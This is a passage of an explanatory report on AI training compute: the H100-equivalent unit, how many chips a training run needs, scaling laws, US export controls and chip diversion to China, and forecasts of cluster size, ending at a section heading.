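# Training-cluster size, demand for AI chips, and whether small diversions of chips matter

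## Training clusters and the units that measure them

A training cluster is a large group of specialised chips, networked closely enough to work together on producing one artificial intelligence (AI) model. Developers want bigger clusters because more computation has tended to yield more capable models. Governments take an interest because the chips are physical goods that come from a handful of firms. In mid-2024 the leading data centers each held computing power equal to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks AI hardware through satellite images and building permits. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that the most powerful site of 2026 would hold the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s.

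Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of such chips to China, but smugglers have still moved some there. A common argument holds that the smuggled lots are too small to matter compared with clusters of this size. Testing that argument requires defining some terms first, because "100,000 chips" can describe four different things, and one of Nvidia's newest chips can do almost nine times as much arithmetic as an H100.

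### Chips, operations and the stages of a model's life

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, which consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, but Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU, and Amazon designs the Trainium. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic operation such as one addition or one multiplication. An amount of computation is measured in FLOP, and the speed at which a chip performs it is measured in FLOP per second.

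The H100's peak speed is 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, or about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP in a day at full speed. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Utilization, the share of peak speed that a job achieves, is often about 40 percent in large training runs. At that rate, an H100 performs roughly 7 × 10^19 FLOP a day and would take nearly one and a half million days to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

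A model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the model predicts each next word in an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The chips doing this work have to share their adjustments with one another every few seconds, so they need fast networks. Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. A training run is one continuous job that produces or substantially improves a model, and either stage can be one.

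Inference is the use of a finished model to answer people or carry out tasks. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) estimates that a single running copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips, though a popular service runs many copies at once. The paper also states that improving a model after pretraining typically takes much less computation than pretraining itself, but it was written before developers began using extensive reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Reinforcement learning also blurs the line between training and inference, because much of its computation goes to generating attempts, which is the same computational process as inference.

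### One run, one cluster, one site, one fleet

Headlines about "the chips behind" a model may refer to any of four quantities. The smallest is usually the number of chips used in one training run. A cluster is a set of networked chips that could carry out such a run, though its owner may split it among several jobs. A site is one data-center campus with one or more clusters. A fleet is all the computing power a developer owns or rents, across all sites and uses.

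Meta's figures show how much these measures can differ. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on 16,000 H100s. It announced two clusters of 24,000 H100s each, and late that year it built another of 100,000. By the end of 2024 the whole company had the equivalent of between 500,000 and 800,000 H100s. A journalist could have accurately reported any of these numbers. The clearest figure for a single Meta site is Epoch AI's projection that the Hyperion campus would hold the equivalent of 5 million H100s on completion, with a first phase operating in January 2028.

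A company's fleet figure can overstate the computing power available to its AI laboratory. Meta also uses accelerators to choose the posts and advertisements that its users see. Epoch AI's guess at the share that went to Meta's AI laboratory in 2024 has a median of 45 percent and a range from 25 to 80 percent. Chips also take months to start running after delivery. Epoch AI estimates that about a quarter of the computing power Meta had bought was not yet running at the end of 2025.

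### The H100-equivalent

The Llama 3 run used one kind of chip, so a plain count describes it well. Fleets contain several generations of chips from several designers, so analysts measure them in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same total peak 8-bit speed. A chip's value in H100e is its peak 8-bit speed divided by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second.

A shipment of 100 Nvidia GB300 NVL72 racks, with 72 chips each, contains 7,200 chips. *Chip Specifications*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, lists each chip's peak 8-bit speed as 5,000 trillion operations per second. Dividing that by the H100's 1,979 trillion gives 2.53 H100 equivalents (H100e) per chip, or about 18,200 H100e for the shipment.

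Nvidia advertises 720,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the rack, or 10,000 trillion per chip, and its H100 page lists 3,958 trillion rather than 1,979 trillion. These figures assume sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips multiplications by zero where the zeros follow a fixed pattern. Without sparsity, the speeds are half as high, according to a footnote in Nvidia's H100 datasheet. Anyone who divides the advertised 10,000 by 1,979 will count the shipment as about 36,400 H100e, twice the correct number. But Nvidia marks the training speeds of its Vera Rubin generation, the successor to the GB300, as "dense", meaning without sparsity, so those figures need no halving.

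The table gives dense speeds throughout.

| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | H100e | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 1.0 | 989 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| H200 | 1,979 | 1.0 | 989 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| B200 | 4,500 | 2.3 | 2,250 | 180 GB | 8 TB/s |
| GB200 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 2,500 | 186 GB | 8 TB/s |
| GB300 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 2,500 | 278 GB | 8 TB/s |
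| Rubin | 17,500 | 8.8 | 4,000 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s |

One weakness of the unit, shown in the first two rows, is that an H100 and an H200 each count as 1 H100e even though the H200 has three-quarters more memory and moves data in and out of it over 40 percent faster. During inference, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly as it produces text, so memory often limits its speed. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that the two chips contain the same logic die and that the H200 performs better at inference because of its memory.

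The conversion to H100e does not account for networking. Nvidia's systems link chips tightly in groups of 8 for the H100 and 72 for the GB200 and GB300. According to SemiAnalysis, an H100 can send 450 gigabytes per second to chips within its group, but only 50 to chips elsewhere in the cluster. A thousand H100s in a warehouse and a thousand in a working cluster both count as 1,000 H100e, although only the second set can train a large model. The difference matters for smuggled chips because their buyers have to supply the network, power and cooling themselves.

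A subtler problem is that the conversion depends on numerical precision. Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers and more exactly with longer ones. Nvidia says it is working on an installation of 27,500 Rubin chips in Japan, which converts to about 243,000 H100e. For a job that needs 16-bit numbers, though, the installation matches only about 111,000 H100s, because Rubin's gains are concentrated in the shorter formats. H100e also fails to reflect some improvements. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* points out that the GB300 has better memory than the GB200 and is 50% faster with 4-bit numbers, but its 8-bit floating-point speed is unchanged. Even "8-bit" is ambiguous, because some chips use 8-bit integers in place of floating-point numbers. Nvidia's published 8-bit integer speed for the GB300 rack is one-thirtieth of its figure for the GB200 rack.

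Power consumption is not proportional to H100e either. Epoch AI estimates server power at 1,275 watts per H100 and 1,833 watts per GB200. Since a GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e, it uses about 725 watts per H100e. Outsiders therefore need to know which chips a developer runs to convert its reported capacity in gigawatts into H100e.

A chip's theoretical peak speed can also overstate its actual performance. Epoch AI's chip sales estimates count Huawei's Ascend 910C, the leading Chinese accelerator of 2025, as a little under 0.8 H100e. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire 2025), an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek found that it delivers 60 percent of an H100's performance. The H100e is precise enough to show whether one fleet has twice or ten times the arithmetic capacity of another, but it is unreliable for differences of 20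 or 30 percent and does not measure whether a set of chips could work as a cluster.

### Why computing power is a strategic resource

Sastry and colleagues gave the fullest early account of why governments can control computing power, known in the field as "compute", more easily than the other ingredients of AI. Chips can be counted and their speeds are published, so a regulator can estimate capacity from a delivery list. No comparable measure exists for the talent of a research team. Whoever holds a chip can refuse to sell it, or can rent it out and later disconnect the customer. A chip is also what economists call a rival good, because nobody else can use the capacity that one developer's job occupies.

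A few firms dominate the manufacture, design and ownership of AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. By Epoch AI's count, chips designed by Nvidia provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's designs provide much of the rest. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of that computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

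Data and algorithms are harder to control than chips. Once someone has downloaded a published method, they can pass it on at almost no cost, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. A thief can also copy a trained model, because its weights are a file. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) concludes that states should treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium, and know where each one is. The comparison fits the production of chips better than their distribution, because no state has ever let enriched uranium circulate through ordinary commercial channels, as chips do. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e through such channels by the end of 2025.

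Sastry and colleagues add that compute is easy to detect, but how easy depends on the size of the installation. They calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, about as much as tens of thousands of US homes. Epoch AI locates the biggest sites by looking for chillers and cooling towers in satellite images. A single server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts and would fit in the back of a van. The seller can count the server when it leaves the factory, but that count doesn't show where it is a year later. The usual argument that compute can be controlled is therefore strong for large clusters and much weaker for small lots.

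Others doubt how much controlling compute can achieve, or for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) accepts that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, but argues that existing policies assume the technical means of controlling it without showing that they work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cautions that AI may come to run on other types of hardware. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) regards a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry as inevitable, and expects export controls to stop working as a tool of foreign policy once that industry exists. McGuire's figures suggest that this is some way off. He calculates that even if Huawei makes twice as many chips as the highest public estimates, they would provide about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025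 and 2 percent in 2027.

### US export controls and diversion

On October 7, 2022, the United States barred the sale to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 design. The same rules restricted the machinery and software for making advanced chips. McGuire says the purpose was to hinder China's ability to develop or run AI models at scale. The controls target data-center chips and do not cover most consumer products, such as gaming cards.

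Nvidia responded with the A800 and the H800, weakened versions that fell just under the limits. The US government blocked those chips too with an update on October 17, 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H100's processing power, and began shipping it in February 2024. Analysts whom Epoch AI cites put 2024 sales of the H20 at about a million units, equivalent to fewer than 170,000 H100e. The US government blocked the H20 in April 2025 and later allowed it again. On December 8, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200, which McGuire calls the most powerful AI chip ever cleared for export to China.

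Diversion is the movement of export-controlled chips to a place or user they were not licensed for. A trader in a third country who buys servers for a local data center and ships them on to China has diverted them. The term also covers chips that never enter China but end up with a company that is not allowed to own them. It excludes the H20s that Nvidia sold while sales were legal, H200s sold under licence, and remote access. McGuire notes that US rules permit Chinese companies to rent American chips through the cloud. A Chinese developer can therefore train a model on thousands of Nvidia chips that were never diverted.

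## How many chips a training run needs

A training run needs enough chips to finish its arithmetic by a deadline:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (peak speed of one chip × utilization × seconds)

An H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers is about 989 trillion operations per second. At 40 percent utilization, it performs about 396 trillion. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, that comes to 3.42 × 10^21 FLOP, so a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days needs about 29,000 H100s. The main uncertainties are the total FLOP and the utilization, since peak speeds are public and the deadline is a choice.

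### Counting the operations

Many developers keep the total secret. For pretraining, outsiders can estimate it with a rule of thumb:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A model's parameters are its weights. Tokens are the words and fragments of words that the model processes. Llama 3's tokens average just under four characters of English.

The 6 goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). In the forward pass, the chip makes a prediction by multiplying each weight by an input and adding the product to a running sum, which is two operations per weight per token. In the backward pass, the chip works out how to change the weights to reduce the error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a model for writing code, explains that the chip has to calculate how the error depends on each weight,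 and also how it depends on each input so that it can pass the correction back to earlier layers. Each calculation takes another multiplication and addition per weight, so the backward pass adds four operations to the forward pass's two, for a total of six.

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its weights, and only these active parameters count toward its training compute. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token, so training it takes 6 × 37 billion, or 222 billion, FLOP per token. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, meaning every token passes through all 405 billion parameters, so training it takes 2,430 billion FLOP per token.

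The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. Attention adds about 4 percent to the computation for Llama 3.1 405B on passages of 8,192 tokens, according to the formula in *CWM*. The omission is larger for DeepSeek-V3. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts that model's computation at about 250 billion FLOP per token, 13 percent more than the rule gives.

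The chips needed for reinforcement learning have to be estimated separately. Generating an attempt takes only forward passes, at two operations per active parameter per token, but memory rather than arithmetic often limits the speed. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, calculated that eight H100s producing 20 tokens per second from a dense trillion-parameter model would have a utilization below 5 percent. Serving many requests at once raises utilization considerably. Still, the 40 percent utilization figure is an assumption about pretraining, and a run that consists largely of generated attempts may need more chips than its FLOP total suggests.

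### What utilization covers

*MLSYSIM* (2026), which describes a tool for modelling AI hardware, lists what the utilization figure has to account for: inefficient code, slow chips that hold up the rest, uneven workloads, pauses to save progress, and chips that slow down when they overheat. Meta's engineers saw Llama 3.1's training speed vary by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day, because the chips ran hotter around noon.

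Analysts also measure utilization in different ways. The usual measure counts only the operations that the model mathematically requires. Chips often do more than that, for instance by repeating part of the forward pass to avoid storing its results. *MLSYSIM* cites a run on 6,144 of Google's TPUs that kept the hardware 57.8 percent busy but had a utilization of 46.2 percent by the usual measure. A planning formula from Nvidia's Megatron-LM software, quoted in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023), has an 8 in place of the 6 because it counts a second forward pass. Analysts can also count attention in different ways. Zhao and colleagues report 43.7 percent for DeepSeek-V3 if they count every pair of tokens, and 38.9 percent if they count only the half that the model needs.

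Benchmarks tend to show higher utilization than real runs. In Nvidia's *Llama 3.1 405B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)*, 2,304 H100s reached 54 percent with 16-bit numbers, while Meta achieved 41 percent on 16,384. But Nvidia's test lasts 50 steps and uses synthetic data, whereas Meta had to keep its cluster running for months. Utilization also depends on software. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (2025) trained a model the size of GPT-3 on 128 H100s with successive versions of Nvidia's software, and utilization rose from 34 to 54 percent over 2024. Forty percent is a fair assumption for a large run on H100s, but a skilled team with mature software might exceed it.

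### Checking the formula on three runs

Three well-known training runs show how accurate the formula is. The total FLOP for Llama and DeepSeek come from the rule of 6, and the figures for GPT-4 are outside estimates.

| Run | Total FLOP | Chips | Utilization (16-bit) | Days by the formula | Days reported or implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.15 × 10^25 | about 25,000 A100s | 32–36% | 89–100 | 90–100 |
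| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 16,384 H100s | 41% | 66 | about 78 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2,048 H800s | 39% | 48 | 54 |

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022 and has not published the details. The figures in the table come from *GPT-4 Tokens*, an online summary of Patel and Wong's analysis, which attributes the low utilization partly to failures that forced OpenAI to restart training from saved copies. The figures' agreement with the formula is weak evidence, because the analysts may well have used the same formula to fill in a missing number. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, published a lower chip count a year later. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) gave the same total compute and the same 90 to 100 days but only about 20,000 A100s, which would require a utilization of 40 to 44 percent. The chip count for GPT-4 is therefore accurate to within about a quarter.

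Llama 3.1 405B is a better test, because Meta published most of the inputs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. From those figures, the rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same total that Meta gives. The paper doesn't state how long the run took, but *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites 30.84 million H100-hours for the finished model. On 16,384 chips, that would take 78 days, 12 more than the formula gives.

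Attention and interruptions can explain most of the gap. Computing attention adds about three days to the estimate. Meta counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day stretch, 419 of them unexpected, and a single faulty chip could force the whole job to restart. Automated recovery kept the cluster doing useful training for more than 90 percent of the elapsed time. Losing a full 10 percent would raise the estimate to about 77 days. The work that turned the pretrained model into an assistant may account for the rest.

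DeepSeek trained its model on H800s, which have slower links between chips than H100s, but Zhao and colleagues' figures imply the same peak arithmetic speed. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days on 2,048 chips. The formula gives 48 days. Replacing the rule of 6 with Zhao and colleagues' 250 billion FLOP per token raises the estimate to 54 days, but a match is expected because their utilization figure comes from the measured speed of training.

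DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, but the table measures its 39 percent utilization against the 16-bit peak, as Zhao and colleagues do. Against the 8-bit peak, utilization would be a little under 20 percent. Combining the 39 percent with the 8-bit speed would give half the number of chips the run actually needed.

The chip-hours also leave out some of the computing used to develop the model. The technical report adds 124,000 chip-hours for later stages of training and excludes earlier research and experiments. The formula has the same limit because it counts only the chips for one successful run.

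In the two cases with published inputs, the formula underestimated the training time by 11 to 16 percent. A developer planning a run would need a margin of about that size, in chips or days.

### What "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" means

In June 2024, Meta's engineers wrote that they would work with "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" in the next few years. They did not say whether they meant one run, one cluster or the company's fleet. If such a number refers to a single run, the formula converts it into FLOP. The table assumes H100s, 16-bit numbers, 40 percent utilization and 100 days.

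| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 146,000 |
| 10^27 | 292,000 |
| 5 × 10^27 | 1.5 million |

A training run that needs "hundreds of thousands" of chips is thus one of roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 26 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B and nearly 50 times that used for GPT-4. Sites capable of such a run existed by late 2025. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month in 16-bit arithmetic. At that rate, 10^27 FLOP would take about two months.

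The larger entries in the table assume that utilization does not fall as clusters grow, which is uncertain. When Meta doubled its cluster from 8,192 to 16,384 chips, utilization fell from 43 to 41 percent because each group of chips had less data to work on at a time. Failures also become more frequent. Patel and Nishball calculated in 2024 that even if every network link lasted five years on average, a new cluster of 100,000 H100s would have its first link failure within about 26 minutes. For 292,000 chips, the same assumption gives 9 minutes. Developers can reduce the disruption by copying the lost state from neighbouring chips instead of restarting from a saved file, and Patel and Nishball reported that most leading laboratories already did so.

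### Changing one assumption at a time

The figure of 292,000 depends heavily on the chip, number format and deadline. Each row below changes only one of these.

| Assumption changed | Chips for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|
| None (H100, 16-bit, 40%, 100 days) | 292,000 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | about 185,000 |
| GB300 in place of H100 | 116,000 |
| 200 days in place of 100 | 146,000 |

**8-bit arithmetic.** Using 8-bit numbers doubles an H100's peak speed, but training speeds up by less because communication between chips does not keep pace. In Nvidia's benchmark, 2,304 H100s took 24.8 days per trillion tokens with 16-bit numbers and 15.7 days with 8-bit numbers. The table uses this gain of 1.58 times; a full doubling would reduce the requirement to 146,000 chips. Patel and Nishball's 2024 figures imply a larger gain than Nvidia's benchmark. They put utilization in very large runs at up to 40 percent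 with 16-bit numbers and 35 percent with 8-bit, which would reduce the requirement to about 167,000 chips.

The newer GB300's peak 16-bit speed is about two and a half times the H100's, so a training run needs proportionally fewer chips. Measurements on single chips suggest that the advantage is real. The hardware constants in *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) imply that a GB300 does 8-bit arithmetic 2.5 to 3.7 times as fast as an H100, depending on its clock speed. A large cluster may not sustain that advantage, especially soon after a chip's release. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball found that nobody had yet completed a large training run on the GB200, the GB300's predecessor, because the software was immature and the cables linking the 72 chips in each rack kept failing.

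Doubling the length of a training run halves the number of chips it needs, because the formula fixes only the product of chips and time. For a developer short of chips, a longer run is the easiest adjustment because it needs no new hardware or software.

If all three changes worked as well together as they do separately, about 37,000 GB300s could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 200 days. A forecast of the number of GPUs can therefore be off by a factor of eight even if it gets the size of the run right. Part of that difference comes from the units, since 37,000 GB300s count as about 93,000 H100e. The remaining factor of three comes from the number format and the extra time.

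### Why runs rarely last much longer than a few months

If time can replace chips, a developer with few chips could in principle train for years, but its rivals would overtake it because chips and algorithms keep improving. A competitor that starts later can get more out of the same budget and still finish first.

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for how long a training run should last at most. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline, and the computing power a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate *g* per year. Waiting to start gives the developer better chips but less time to use them. The two effects balance when 1/*g* years remain, so a run longer than that wastes money. The paper estimates *g* at 0.281 for hardware alone, which makes the limit 3.6 years. Algorithms also improve, and a developer largely commits to a training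 method at the start. Adding the paper's estimated rate of 0.541 for algorithms lowers the limit to 1.2 years.

In 2025, Epoch AI revised the inputs, assuming that each year better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 3 and computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.35. The resulting limit on a run's length is 8.6 months, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 6.1 to 14.2. Epoch AI left out budget growth, which would shorten the limit further, reasoning that developers can add newly bought chips to a run in progress.

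Training for somewhat more or less time than this optimum makes little difference. With a deadline one year away and Epoch AI's rates, a run of 6 months or the full 12 months achieves about 6 percent less than one of 8.6 months, while a run of 3 months achieves a third less. The model thus gives a good reason not to train for two years, but it does not explain why GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 took only about 54 to 100 days each.

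*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* reaches a similar conclusion from data on past runs. Those runs fit within all but the shortest of Sevilla and colleagues' limits, but the data do not support the idea that developers use this calculation to decide how long to train. An Epoch AI researcher, commenting on the paper, defended the original argument as an upper bound on training length and agreed that other considerations also affect the choice.

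Some of the reasons to keep a run short are practical. Patel and Wong held that the binding constraint on a run is the need to get results soon enough to learn from them and change the design. Sevilla and colleagues add that hardware breaks, bugs can force a team to discard a half-finished run, and uncertainty about future progress makes long commitments unattractive. A developer that rents its chips has another reason to train quickly, because it can wait for prices to fall and then use more chips for a shorter time.

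Epoch AI found that training times for the largest language models had nonetheless grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that pace, they would reach the 8.6-month limit around 2027. After that, a developer that wanted a larger run would have to use more chips or get more computation from each one.

The limit matters most to those with few chips. Under the assumptions of the first table of chip counts, 20,000 H100s would need four years to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP. In 8.6 months, they could complete a run of about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly five times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

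## Why training runs were expected to grow, and how the forecasts fared

A developer with 20,000 H100s falls behind only if its rivals keep training larger models. Forecasters in 2024 and 2025 expected them to, because a language model's errors fall predictably as its training compute rises, and because compute had been growing several-fold a year. Some predicted clusters of a million chips by 2026 and ten million by 2028. Their predictions about sites have held up well so far, but predictions about single training runs have held up less well, as far as outsiders can tell.

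### How loss falls with compute

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Researchers average this loss over text the model was not trained on. A loss of 1.9 means the model gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 15 percent.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, provided the developer chose the best model size for the amount of compute. Ten times as much compute therefore multiplies the loss by 0.89, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. They saw no sign of the trend flattening at the largest scales they tested, but noted that it must flatten before loss reaches zero.

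Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula that includes the flattening:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. A/N^α is the added loss from having limited parameters, and B/D^β is the added loss from training on limited text. Because compute is about 6ND, a developer with a fixed budget can have more parameters only by training on fewer tokens. The split is best when shifting compute from one to the other no longer lowers the loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that α and β are nearly equal, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters, about 20, stays almost constant as budgets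 grow.

For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues had instead recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule, which controls how quickly the adjustments to the weights shrink during training. The earlier experiments had used the same schedule for every run, which made training on less data look worse than it was. To test their own rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters that had been trained on 300 billion tokens using the same compute.

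The rule held up better than the constants in a later check. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the original fitting software had stopped too early. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted how Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla. The corrected constants (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658) imply about 20.

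The table applies the corrected constants at 20 tokens per parameter. The last column assumes 16-bit numbers, 40 percent utilization and 100 days.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Improvement on the row above | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.960 | – | 290 |
| 10^25 | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.912 | 0.048 | 2,900 |
| 10^26 | 913 billion | 18 trillion | 1.880 | 0.032 | 29,000 |
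| 10^27 | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 1.859 | 0.021 | 292,000 |
| 10^28 | 9.1 trillion | 183 trillion | 1.845 | 0.014 | 2.9 million |

Each tenfold increase in compute yields about two-thirds as much improvement as the one before. Going from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP takes another 263,000 H100s and raises the average probability of the right token from 15.3 to 15.6 percent. The exact losses are only illustrative. The fit used dense models with at most about 16 billion parameters, so the lower rows are long extrapolations.

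Developers often depart from the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A smaller model trained on more text costs less to run, which matters to a company with millions of users. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 39 tokens per parameter, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 400 per active parameter.

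### Why larger runs looked worth buying

An improvement of 0.021 is small for a quarter of a million chips, but small differences in loss can go with noticeable differences in ability. The corrected formula gives Gopher a loss of 2.000 and Chinchilla 1.974, a gap of 0.026, which is close to the improvement it predicts for the step from 10^26 to 10^27. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent, more than 7 points above Gopher. One pair of models is not enough to establish how differences in loss translate into exam scores.

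Predictability also made the spending easier to justify. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once. The developer takes less risk if it can predict that model's loss from small runs, though the formula doesn't predict which new skills will come with the lower loss or what customers will pay for them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the commercial case for larger clusters in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that the GPT-4 cluster cost about $500 million to build, and noted that Microsoft and OpenAI were already reporting AI revenue in the billions. He argued that every tenfold increase in investment had paid for itself, and that companies would keep funding the next one as long as that continued. His argument relied on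 two or three past increases, each far smaller than the ones he was predicting.

### Growth of four to five times a year

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates updated in November 2026. The 90 percent confidence interval is fourfold to sixfold growth a year.

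Some earlier work had suggested a slowdown. Epoch AI reported slower growth for large models between 2016 and 2022, and the analyst Lohn found in 2023 that growth had slowed after about 2017. Part of the disagreement is over which models to count, since Epoch AI's newer definition of a frontier model gives a noticeably faster trend than its old one.

For frontier models since 2018, Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.2 times a year and broke it down into three parts:

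| Source of growth | Increase per year | 80 percent range | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips per run | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | about 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | about 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | about 27% |

The three rates multiply to about 3.6 rather than 4.2, because Epoch AI has incomplete data for some models. Better utilization may have added another factor of 1.1 a year, but only 22 models had usable data.

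So the number of chips has grown much more slowly than total compute. GPT-4's training run used roughly 25,000 chips in 2022. If that number grew 1.69 times a year, it would reach about 200,000 in 2026, which is one simple way to get the "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" that developers and analysts talk about.

If runs stop getting longer around 2027, as the economics of run length suggest, developers will need another source for a third of the growth. To replace it with more chips alone, they would have to multiply the number of chips in a run by about 2.6 each year.

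### The forecasts

Aschenbrenner started from the GPT-4 cluster, which he estimated at about 10,000 H100e, and assumed that the largest training cluster would grow 3.2-fold, or half an order of magnitude, each year. He therefore projected a cluster of 100,000 H100e in 2024, a million in 2026, 10 million in 2028 and 100 million in 2030.

Epoch AI's forecasts of November 2025 covered a shorter period. It predicted that the Colossus 2 site in Memphis would have 1.4 million H100e in 2026, and calculated that the largest training run could use around 2.5 million H100e in two years if the trend held.

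*Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, was less specific about dates. It used xAI's 100,000 GPUs in Memphis as the scale of the leading runs. It predicted that American developers would move up to clusters of 300,000 to 500,000 GPUs and beyond, and that a single frontier model would require millions of GPUs by 2030.

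| Forecaster | Prediction | Kind | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 100,000 H100e in 2024 | Cluster | Correct |
| Aschenbrenner | 1 million H100e in 2026 | Cluster | Correct for a site, slightly low |
| Aschenbrenner | 10 million H100e in 2028 | Cluster | Open, above all known plans |
| Epoch AI | 1.4 million H100e at Colossus 2 in 2026 | Site | Correct |
| Epoch AI | 2.5 million H100e by late 2027 | Single run | Open, looks too high |
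| CSIS | 300,000–500,000 GPUs | Cluster | Correct for sites, no known run |
| CSIS | Millions of GPUs by 2030 | Single run | Open |

### How the site forecasts did

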